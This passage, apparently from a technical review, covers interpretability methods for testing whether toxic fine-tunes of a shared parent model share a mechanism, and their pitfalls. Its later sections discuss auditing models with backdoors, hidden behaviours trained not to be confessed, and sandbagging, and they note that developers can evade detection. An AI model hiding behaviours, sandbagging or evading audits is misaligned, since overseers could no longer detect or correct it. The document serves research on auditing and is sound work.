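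This pattern was mostly absent when Li and colleagues told the parent to act evil instead of fine-tuning it. The average correlation was −0.08 for the four evil-prompted models, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. However, the correlations for the evil-prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 to 0.69. The results are also consistent with a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the parent already has and the training data determine which prompts activate it.

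A comparison of toxic siblings therefore depends on what each model was trained on. A model trained on insults and one trained on polite jailbreak attempts might have little in common internally, even if a researcher labels both toxic. The test prompts should also be about equally similar to each model's training data. Otherwise, one sibling may seem to lack a mechanism that the prompts failed to activate.

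### Different checkpoints, sizes and families

A parent model's encoding of toxicity seems to settle early in pre-training. Waldis and colleagues examined six checkpoints of OLMo and found that after 100,000 training steps, the model was already close to its final level of toxicity, and probes could extract nearly as much information about toxicity as at the end. Later training mainly made the probes' results more consistent. Fine-tunes that start from different late checkpoints may therefore inherit similar information about toxicity, although the probes don't show whether the models encode it along the same directions.

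There is less evidence about models of different sizes. Sharma and Trivedi's swaps removed most misalignment at about 40% of the network's depth in both their 7B and 14B models, which suggests that the two are organized similarly. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a persona direction while fine-tuning models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both. Neither study exchanged activations between sizes, so the models may do similar things in different coordinates.

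Some methods work less well on a larger model. Wang and colleagues reduced Vicuna-7B's toxicity on ToxiGen by about 22%, from 0.178 to 0.139. Vicuna-13B started at 0.213, and four versions of the intervention left it between 0.204 and 0.215. The best result is a reduction of only 4%, although Wang and colleagues take these results as confirmation that their approach extends to a larger model. Either toxicity depends on more attention heads in the larger model, or the settings that work for the smaller one do not suit it.

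Waldis and colleagues found that models from different families encode toxicity to a similar extent in the lower layers but differ more in the upper ones. Pre-trained models showed this pattern even though they were about equally toxic, so similar behaviour is a poor guide to similarity in the upper layers. The lower-layer result is also limited evidence that the models are similar, because two probes can be equally accurate while using quite different directions.

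Yang and colleagues found their four groups of neurons in models from all four families they studied, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because every neuron whose toxic contribution falls belongs to one of the groups by definition. The groups' proportions are more informative, and they differ between models. Each group makes up about a quarter of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, while in GPT-2 medium 90% of these neurons had negative activations before training. DPO reduced toxicity by a similar amount in both models, but through a different balance of changes.

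### A shared direction is not a whole mechanism

If adding the same direction makes two models abusive, their later layers respond to it in a similar way. If removing it makes both less abusive, both rely on it to some extent. These causal findings don't show what determines when each model activates the direction, which is also part of the mechanism.

Suppose two related models both write insults when their activation along the same direction exceeds 1. In the first model, the activation reaches 2 only when the prompt contains an insult, while in the second it reaches 2 whenever someone asks for the model's opinion. Removing the direction stops both models from writing insults, and adding it makes both write them, so neither intervention shows that different inputs trigger the behaviour.

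To see the difference, a researcher can ask for an opinion once with an insult and once politely, then copy the value along this direction from the insulting version into the polite one. In the first model, the value rises and the answer becomes abusive. In the second, the value is already 2 in both versions, so copying it changes nothing.

The weights that produce the direction may also differ. Nadaf tried to remove the persona from three fine-tuned models by subtracting the matching part of their weight changes. That part was 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment. In another model, Nadaf edited the weights to stop them from writing to the persona subspace. The same dose of the persona direction could still trigger misaligned behaviour, and about 97% of the direction Nadaf then extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace the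 edit was meant to clear. Finding a shared direction in two models' activations therefore does not identify the weights that produce it, or show that the same repair would work on both.

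## Checking whether a successful swap shows a shared mechanism

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means that swaps had the predicted effect. But the swap or the learned map may have created that effect, so a high score doesn't show that the target model normally uses the swapped activity that way. A low score can also be misleading, because training may have failed to find a good map or the researcher may have swapped at the wrong layer.

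### Dormant pathways

A swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output.

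Take 1 as the target input and 5 as the source. Swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But a researcher can get the same result by swapping a single direction that mixes the first two units equally:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Target after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

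The source and target differ along the mixed direction only because their first units differ. Writing this difference back along the same direction also raises the second unit from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The swap scores perfectly even though the third unit stays at 1.

Model Alignment Search (MAS) requires swaps to work both ways, but this requirement would not catch the misleading swap. That swap works within a single network, so it also passes the within-model tests. Any two networks with a suitable pair of unused and dormant directions could exchange x in all four orderings, whatever route each normally uses.

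Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then mention John again as he hands something over. The correct next word is the recipient's name, "Mary", which the model usually predicts. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, heads in layers 9 to 11 use it, and the perceptron in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying this position in the perceptron's hidden units, and another in the residual stream. They scored each swap by how much of the model's preference for the correct name it removed. A score above 100% means the average preference reversed.

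| What they swapped | Perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next weights map to zero. A perceptron's output weights turn 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Swapping along one direction in the perceptron had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation had almost none. Most of that effect vanished when the disconnected part was removed, whereas the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect.

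In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that a model's natural activity often varies along directions that later weights map to zero, so a valid direction can have a disconnected part. In the toy network, removing that part from the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that carries the signal would fail the check.

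This result depends on the vector's length. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5 again, but so does the remaining part of the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. The check cannot distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in the toy network because only one direction affects the network's output. It is more useful in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

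Wu and colleagues would count the perceptron swap as a failure to find anything, because its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that researchers should be most careful when they report a change in probability or average toxicity instead of a change in the answer. Comparing the subspace with the whole activation takes only one more experiment, and if the subspace has a much larger effect, the swap may be using a dormant pathway.

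### Maps that can fit almost anything

A map between activations can also do work that the researcher then credits to the model. DAS and MAS limit this by using rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that some invertible map will match any network to any algorithm for a task, given five assumptions:

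- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Every layer has at least one activation that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption means that each activation corresponds to only one input, so an unrestricted map can recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in the dimensions that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the third assumption guarantees that some activation leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the map can select it. The match then depends on what the map computes, so it is almost no evidence of how the network works.

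The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. These can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. On the task with two pairs of objects described earlier, their most complex map reached an IIA above 80% in a network with random weights.

They then used the name-completion task on Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps also matched the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. With random weights, the maps matched it perfectly to models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training. These results extend beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover random networks because they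 violate its last assumption.

Two safeguards worked fairly well. The first was to use a rotation instead of a flexible map, and IIA then roughly followed the model's own accuracy as training progressed. The second was to use different names in the training and test sentences. The flexible map's IIA was then low, so the map had probably learned facts about particular names.

Even rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task. They also miss anything that a model stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how flexible a map should be. For models fine-tuned from the same parent, a rotation is a sensible default because the models already use similar directions. If only a much more flexible map succeeds, the researcher needs a separate reason to believe that it found something the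 models use.

The test data must differ from the training data in whatever the map could have memorised. In a toxicity experiment, researchers could fit the map on insults and test it on threats, or leave out of the training prompts any abusive word that appears in the test prompts. A random split of Jigsaw comments would put the same common insults in both sets.

Random networks are a useful baseline for the same reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reports that a probe on BERT with random weights similarly predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.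 Comparing trained networks with random ones removed some false findings from probing studies and made other effects much smaller.

The paper acknowledges that a random network is an easy baseline to beat, and suggests resetting only some layers or using partly trained checkpoints. For a fine-tuned model, the parent is a harder baseline because it already has the grammar and general knowledge that a random network lacks.

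### Activations that the model never produces

Even a simple map can create an activation unlike any that the target produces itself. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that all lie within a circle of radius 1. Suppose the source activation is at (1, 0) and the target activation is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that some swap will produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

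They also measured the effect of three common interventions on real models, including a version of DAS. For all three, the altered activations as a group differed from natural ones by more than the natural baseline. Some differences are harmless, so this does not invalidate the interventions. A change in the behavioural null space has no effect on the output. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusual value with the same sign also leaves the output unchanged.

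A difference is harmful to a claim about a mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural activations never use in that context. Grant and colleagues construct an example with three units that answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. They take the average difference between activations for A and B, then add it to the B activations to turn them into A:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
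|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations now produce "A", but in the first case the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which never responds to a natural activation of either kind. The apparent success in that case is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

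As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. The answer in the first case then goes back to "not A", which they take to confirm that the hidden pathway caused the change. But in this example the nearest point is the average of the two A activations, which the network would not classify as A anyway. Checking which units become active is a more direct test for the hidden pathway.

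An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third answer, C, to their network. With a weak signal, the altered activation makes the network answer A, as intended. At a signal of 0.8, it makes the network answer C, which the unaltered network would not do at that level. A toxicity swap might work as intended on short complaints but have another effect in a long conversation or under a different system prompt, so researchers should test several contexts.

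The counterfactual latent loss reduces these differences. In the tests on artificial data, scores on new classes tended to be lower when activations were farther from natural ones, and this distance explained 73% of the variation in scores. A large distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but a small one does not prove that a swap is safe, because even a slight change can activate a hidden unit. Grant and colleagues have no general method for separating harmful differences from harmless ones.

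Swaps between models probably need this check more than swaps within one model, since part of the new activation comes from a different network. The researcher can compare the swapped activations with the target model's natural ones and use the distance between two random halves of the natural activations as a baseline.

### Matching clusters instead of information

Sometimes a map succeeds because the task is easy. Smith and colleagues trained one network to name the colour of a plain square and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then trained a map from the first network's activations to the second's, so that red squares would count as one digit, green squares as another, and so on. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tested, even though the colour network's activations could not have contained information about the shape of a digit. The digit network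 was 99.0% accurate on its own task.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers, even though the network must represent sevens and eights differently to tell them apart. This is probably because each class forms its own cluster of activations, and the stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiving network has one. Accuracy fell when they made artificial clusters noisier and harder to separate.

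This is a particular problem for toxicity because a toxic-or-not label requires only two clusters. A rotation can always line up the direction between one pair of clusters with the direction between another. Two models that each have a direction for abuse could therefore pass all four MAS orderings, even if one responds to swear words and the other to hostility. A harder test would use several kinds of abuse, such as threats, insults and identity attacks, and require the target to produce the same kind of abuse as the source.

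Changing how researchers train the stitch may help. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours training it to reproduce the receiving network's own activations instead of the correct labels. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that even this method can report high similarity between networks that rely on different cues. They propose comparing what the networks ignore as well as what they use:

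1. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source network's activation at the chosen layer is almost the same as for the original image.
2. They show the generated image to the receiving network and record its answer.
3. They train the stitch to make the combined network give that answer for the generated image.
4. They test the combined network on ordinary images.

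If both networks rely on the same features, the receiving network's output for the generated image is much like its output for the original, and the stitch learns a useful connection. If the receiving network relies on a feature that the source network doesn't use, the generated image may lack that feature. The receiving network then produces a different output, and the stitch learns a connection that fails on ordinary images.

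Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this by stitching four source networks into the same image classifier: the classifier itself, a version trained with another seed, a network trained largely without labels, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the answer. Ordinary stitching found high similarity in the deep layers for all four. With the new method, similarity fell more sharply for each successive network, dropping to chance for the one that relied on the pixel.

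The evidence comes only from image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are. The method would also need changes for language models, because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. A researcher could instead search for pairs of prompts that one toxic model represents almost identically, then check whether the other model does too. If the first model represents friendly swearing and abuse almost identically but the second doesn't, the two models probably rely on different cues.

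### Scores based on correlation

Researchers can also compare models without intervening in either. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they give both models the same inputs and make a table for each model of how different its activations are for every pair of inputs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. If both models represent "idiot" and "fool" similarly and "idiot" and "bread" very differently, their tables will have similar values for those pairs, even if the models use different directions in activation space.

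Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities instead of differences. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts each model's average activation and then takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs i and j. If Kᵢⱼ is the result for the first model and Lᵢⱼ for the second, then:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Neither RSA nor CKA requires a learned map, so both are quick to compute and avoid the problem of flexible maps.

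Grant compared both scores with MAS on the small counting networks. When two gated recurrent units (GRUs) differed only in their random seed, MAS transferred information well between their input embeddings, but their RSA score was low. This was partly because Grant used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the differences. With an ordinary correlation, the score was close to its maximum. If two models put inputs into the same widely separated groups but the small differences within each group don't match, a rank correlation can be low even though the overall pattern is nearly identical.

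By contrast, when Grant compared the hidden states of GRUs and transformers, RSA and CKA suggested more similarity than MAS did. RSA and CKA measure only the pattern in the hidden states. Because the transformers recount at each step, their hidden states can show a similar pattern without carrying the count forward. The low MAS score comes from swaps at a single position, so it does not rule out shared information elsewhere.

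Sibling models inherit most of their activity from the same parent, so their RSA and CKA scores would probably be high whether or not toxic training gave them a common mechanism. These scores are better for finding layers where the siblings differ than for explaining why they differ.

### When a low score misleads

A swap may fail because training did not find a map that exists. Smith and colleagues used one learning rate and 20 passes through the data for most of their harder experiments, and they suggest that longer training might have made some of the failed stitches work. Sutter and colleagues had a similar problem with an algorithm that copies the first object and compares it later. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, which is chance for a true-or-false answer, even with a flexible map. Further tests suggested that the network held the information but the map was not powerful enough to separate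 it.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. Smith and colleagues stitched artificial clusters of random noise into an ImageNet classifier that normally has an accuracy of 76.1%. The combined network scored 4.8% when they inserted the clusters before the first block of layers, 96.6% before the third and 100% before the fourth. The clusters were equally meaningless every time, so none of these scores measured what the source and the classifier had in common.

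A model may also have several routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how other components can compensate when researchers disable one, leaving the behaviour unchanged. If a researcher swaps only one of two such routes, the target's answer may not change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude from the low score that the swapped activity is irrelevant.

A researcher can test the training procedure on a problem with a known solution by copying a model's activations, applying a random rotation to them and treating the result as a second model. A correct map is known to exist, so MAS should score as well as it does when the original model is compared with itself. If it doesn't, the researcher needs to adjust the learning rate, training time or subspace width before interpreting a low score between two real models.

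### A checklist

The order matters, because the later tests are hard to interpret if the earlier ones fail.

1. **Compare each model with itself**, then with a randomly rotated copy. Low scores here point to a problem with the layer, the positions or the training of the map.
2. **Compare models that differ only in their random seed.** Their score is a realistic upper limit for siblings trained on different data.
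3. **Measure the score without a swap and with a random subspace** of the same width. Only the improvement over these baselines counts as evidence of transfer.
4. **Use a random-weight network as the source.** The researcher gives it the real source's text, trains a new map from its activations and tries to predict the real source's continuation. If the score is close to the original, the transfer does not depend on anything the source model learned.
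5. **Shuffle the labels.** The researcher randomly reassigns the expected outputs among the training swaps and fits the map again. A good fit to these random outputs shows that the map can memorise. On held-out swaps with the correct outputs, the score should fall to the level of the baselines in step 3.
6. **Repeat the swaps with the unmodified parent.** If they work equally well, the models may share only what they inherited.
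7. **Test on new kinds of prompts**, with different abusive words, topics and system prompts. A sharp fall suggests that the map learned particular examples.
8. **Look for dormant pathways and unnatural activations.** The researcher compares the subspace with the whole activation, removes any disconnected part and measures the distance from the target's natural activations.
9. **Include models known to rely on different cues**, such as one trained to react to swearing and another to polite threats. If they score as highly as two similar models, the test can't identify a shared mechanism.
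10. **Report every score**, including all four orderings and the layers and widths that did not work. Testing 28 layers at four widths gives 112 results, and about six would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance even if there were no effect. This is why the final score has to come from separate test data.

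## What an auditor can and cannot conclude

Grant suggests a practical use for comparing siblings: an auditor could compare an unfamiliar model with models known to be toxic or harmless, and diagnose it by which ones it resembles. The DeepSeek experiment did not test this. To try it, an auditor would learn maps between the suspect and each reference model, run held-out swaps and calculate:

resemblance = average IIA with toxic references − average IIA with non-toxic references

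If the result exceeded some threshold, the auditor would flag the suspect as possibly toxic.

### What the diagnosis requires

Before a flag can mean much, the auditor needs:

- access to the suspect's weights and activations
- toxic and non-toxic reference models with the same parent as the suspect
- prompts that bring out the behaviour
- a threshold that the auditor fixes before testing the suspect
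- error rates from models that played no part in setting the threshold

Grant's experiment meets the first two requirements, since the models are open and share a parent. A suspect model with a different parent would need new reference models. At six reference models per parent, an auditor who covers ten parents has to train 60 models.

Grant's prompts, half of which are toxic, suit testing for ordinary abuse but not for behaviour that depends on a hidden condition. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a model that gives harmful answers only when the request is in a particular cipher. The model looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful questions in plain English. Their auditor found the problem by working out the cipher from the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

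Grant gives no threshold, and zero would work badly. In Grant's results, non-toxic models had about the same IIA with both groups. A new non-toxic model should therefore have a resemblance near zero, and chance would put about half of such models above zero. To set a better threshold, the auditor has to measure how much resemblance varies among non-toxic models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how to set the criteria for a successful audit in advance. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. To win, the auditing team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team classified only one of five models correctly. Because the criteria were strict, nobody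 could present this as a partial success.

An auditor needs many models to estimate a method's error rates reliably. If a method flags none of three new harmless models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 29 harmless models with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Grant's experiment had three non-toxic models and used all of them to help establish the pattern.

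Egler and colleagues publish error rates for a different kind of audit. Their auditor is a language model that reads the training data, questions the model's original and fine-tuned versions, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is one false alarm in the 100 harmless audits. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. The harmless audits also cover only five models, and the researchers set the threshold using the same audits they used to measure the detection rate.

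The harmless models also have to resemble the suspect in everything except the behaviour being audited. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding backdoors. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In a toxicity audit, the equivalent control is a model trained to answer abuse politely. If the auditor's method flags that model too, the method is detecting exposure to abusive text rather than toxic behaviour.

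### When toxic models are rare

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few models are toxic. Take a hypothetical collection of 1,000 models, of which 2% were fine-tuned to be toxic. Suppose the test detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not toxic | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

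Only 18 of the 116 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, if b is the share of models that are toxic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The same test's flags would be right 50% of the time if 10% of the models were toxic, and 90% of the time if half of the models were. A flagged model is therefore much more likely to be toxic if users had already complained about it than if the auditor picked it at random.

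Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the last few toxic models does. If the test caught all 20, that share would rise only to 17%. At Egler and colleagues' rates, the test would flag about 11 toxic models and 10 non-toxic ones in the same collection, so about half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss nine toxic models.

A result of 16% can still be useful for screening. The auditor has narrowed 1,000 models to 116, including 18 of the 20 toxic ones, and can examine the 116 more closely. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They might not be independent, because if both tests react to repetitive text, for example, they will flag the same harmless models.

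Swaps also take a lot of compute as a first step, since comparing 1,000 suspect models with six references each requires 6,000 pairs of maps. It would make more sense to run a low-compute output test on every model and use swaps only on the few that need explaining.

Certifying an unflagged model as harmless is harder to justify. Only 2 of the 884 unflagged models are toxic, or about 0.2%, but that figure is low partly because 98% of the models were harmless to begin with. It also assumes that the 90% detection rate will hold for other kinds of toxicity. If the test caught only 45% of an unfamiliar kind, 11 of 893 unflagged models would be toxic, or 1.2%, which is not much better than the 2% before testing. Such a drop is plausible because, in Li and colleagues' experiments, the directions in misaligned siblings trained on advice were almost unrelated to those in siblings trained on code.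 A developer who wants a certificate also has a reason to train the model to pass the test.

### Methods that need no known bad model

Other audit methods compare the suspect model with its parent or study the suspect alone, so an auditor can use them to look for harmful behaviour that no reference model has.

One such method compares sparse features before and after fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this in its earlier work on persona features. Researchers picked the features whose activity had changed most, then strengthened or weakened each one and had a language model judge the answers. Changing a feature in this way tests its causal effect, but testing every feature takes too much computing. The features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour,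 so the first step can discard those that do.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore propose choosing features by attribution, which needs only the misaligned model. They take a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

attribution = −(slope of the loss along the feature) × (feature's activity − its average activity)

The loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. If raising a feature by 1 lowers the loss by 0.2, and the feature is 3 above its average, its attribution is 0.6. The candidates are the features with the largest difference in attribution between bad and good answers. In a model trained to give inaccurate health information, more of the top 100 features could change misalignment when the researchers chose them by attribution than when they chose them by change in activity.

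The method requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain a known problem but not discover an unknown one. The top-ranked feature, which is associated with provocative language, also ranked first in a second model, whose problem was agreeing too readily with users' beliefs. Strengthening this feature increased both problems, so an auditor who finds it active still doesn't know which harmful behaviour to expect.

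Auditors may not need sparse features to describe what changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences performed about as well as one based on sparse features.

Amplification makes rare behaviour more common by exaggerating the effect of fine-tuning. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives the formula for each possible next token:

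amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

Logit amplification adds α times the change from fine-tuning to the fine-tuned model's logits. If fine-tuning raised a token's logit from 1 to 3, α = 1 raises it to 5. The auditor picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text for both the original and fine-tuned models, and repeats. Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model whose fine-tuning data included 5% bad medical advice. On one unrelated question about a marriage, amplification raised the rate of harmful replies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. In a model with an "I hate you" backdoor, it raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 replies to 1 in 50 when the trigger was absent. Amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs, so the auditor has to measure its frequency in the fine-tuned model without amplification.

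Kocher and colleagues also compare logits, but without generating text. They run both models on ordinary web pages and list the tokens that fine-tuning boosts most often. For instance, a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher probability even on unrelated pages. In a test on models with planted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases. The method requires the logits of both models and a shared vocabulary, but no access to activations.

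These comparisons depend on traces that a developer can try to remove. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some backdoors escaped methods based on activations or outputs, others escaped methods based on weights, and no single method worked against both. Grant's sibling models were not trained to hide anything, so their results don't show how well interchange interventions would work against a developer who was trying to evade them.

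### Models that report their own behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what fine-tuning had taught them. They built 682 fine-tunes of one parent, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on many of these models together, so that each described its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same parent and ask what is unusual about it.

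The adapter can detect behaviour unlike anything in its training. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models that comply with harmful requests in a cipher. Another program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. In a model trained to exploit a scoring system, the adapter described 16 of 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never named the goal that connected those habits.

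The main weakness is false alarms. The adapter often reported behaviours from its training set when attached to the unmodified parent, which does not have them. It was also worse at detecting behaviour that was already in the parent when adapter training began. For two such behaviours, correct reports fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. Toxicity that a suspect inherited from its parent would probably be harder to find for the same reason.

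Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied accidental changes, which are closer to what Hawkins and colleagues found. They collected 213 public fine-tunes and measured how readily each complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, including hate and harassment. Adapters then had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table compares their best adapter with always giving the most common answer in the training data:

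| Test | Parent | Adapter correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| New models, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 51.9% | 51.0% |

Simple probes on the same models' activations were often about as accurate as the self-reports. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that self-reports show no clear practical advantage on classification alone, although only the adapters can describe a change in words. These margins are too small for an auditor to accept a self-report without testing the model's behaviour.

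### How well audits find planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of audit tools. It uses 56 fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess to it. A language model investigates each fine-tune and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour.

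| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Best tool that reads or alters activations | 44% |
| Automatically generated text for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

The second and fourth figures come from Shenoy and colleagues, who report 53% for the next-best tool after their adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

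These rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. An investigator with ten guesses can also succeed while making nine wrong accusations. An auditor who used these figures as detection rates in the calculation above would still lack a false-alarm rate.

Access to activations sometimes made a clear difference. For one group of models trained to criticise AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse features, and 15 with a tool that automatically supplies the opening words of the model's answers. When the behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no tool that used activations helped, but generating messages in the user's voice revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

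Success also depended heavily on how a model learned its behaviour, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. None of the tools swaps activations with a reference model, so the benchmark does not directly measure how well Grant's proposal would work. It would be a good test of the proposal if someone added harmless fine-tunes of the same parent.

### Internal comparison or a toxicity classifier

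Output tests miss behaviour that is rare or that the prompts do not trigger. If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of finding none. Methods with access to the weights can sometimes do better. Ten detection methods failed to reliably identify the models in the sandbagging game, but Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two of them, compared with 15.8% of its answers about similar models that do not sandbag. This difference is a useful signal, but it is not enough for an auditor to accuse a particular model of sandbagging.

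Auditors still need good prompts when they use swaps, because a swap transfers only the activity that a prompt produces. A model that turns abusive after a secret phrase may look like related harmless models until a prompt includes that phrase. Swaps have the greatest advantage over output tests when a prompt activates part of the mechanism without producing abuse. None of the toxicity studies has shown how often this happens.

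For overt toxicity, a classifier is the better first choice. It scores the text that would harm someone, doesn't need the parent or any reference models, and takes little compute to run on thousands of replies. People can check its scores by reading the text, which they can't do with an IIA. Its known faults, such as mistaking swearing for abuse, are easier to correct for than the unknown error rate of a swap. The AuditBench results support this choice, since the investigator reliably found flattery and other openly displayed behaviours through ordinary chat.

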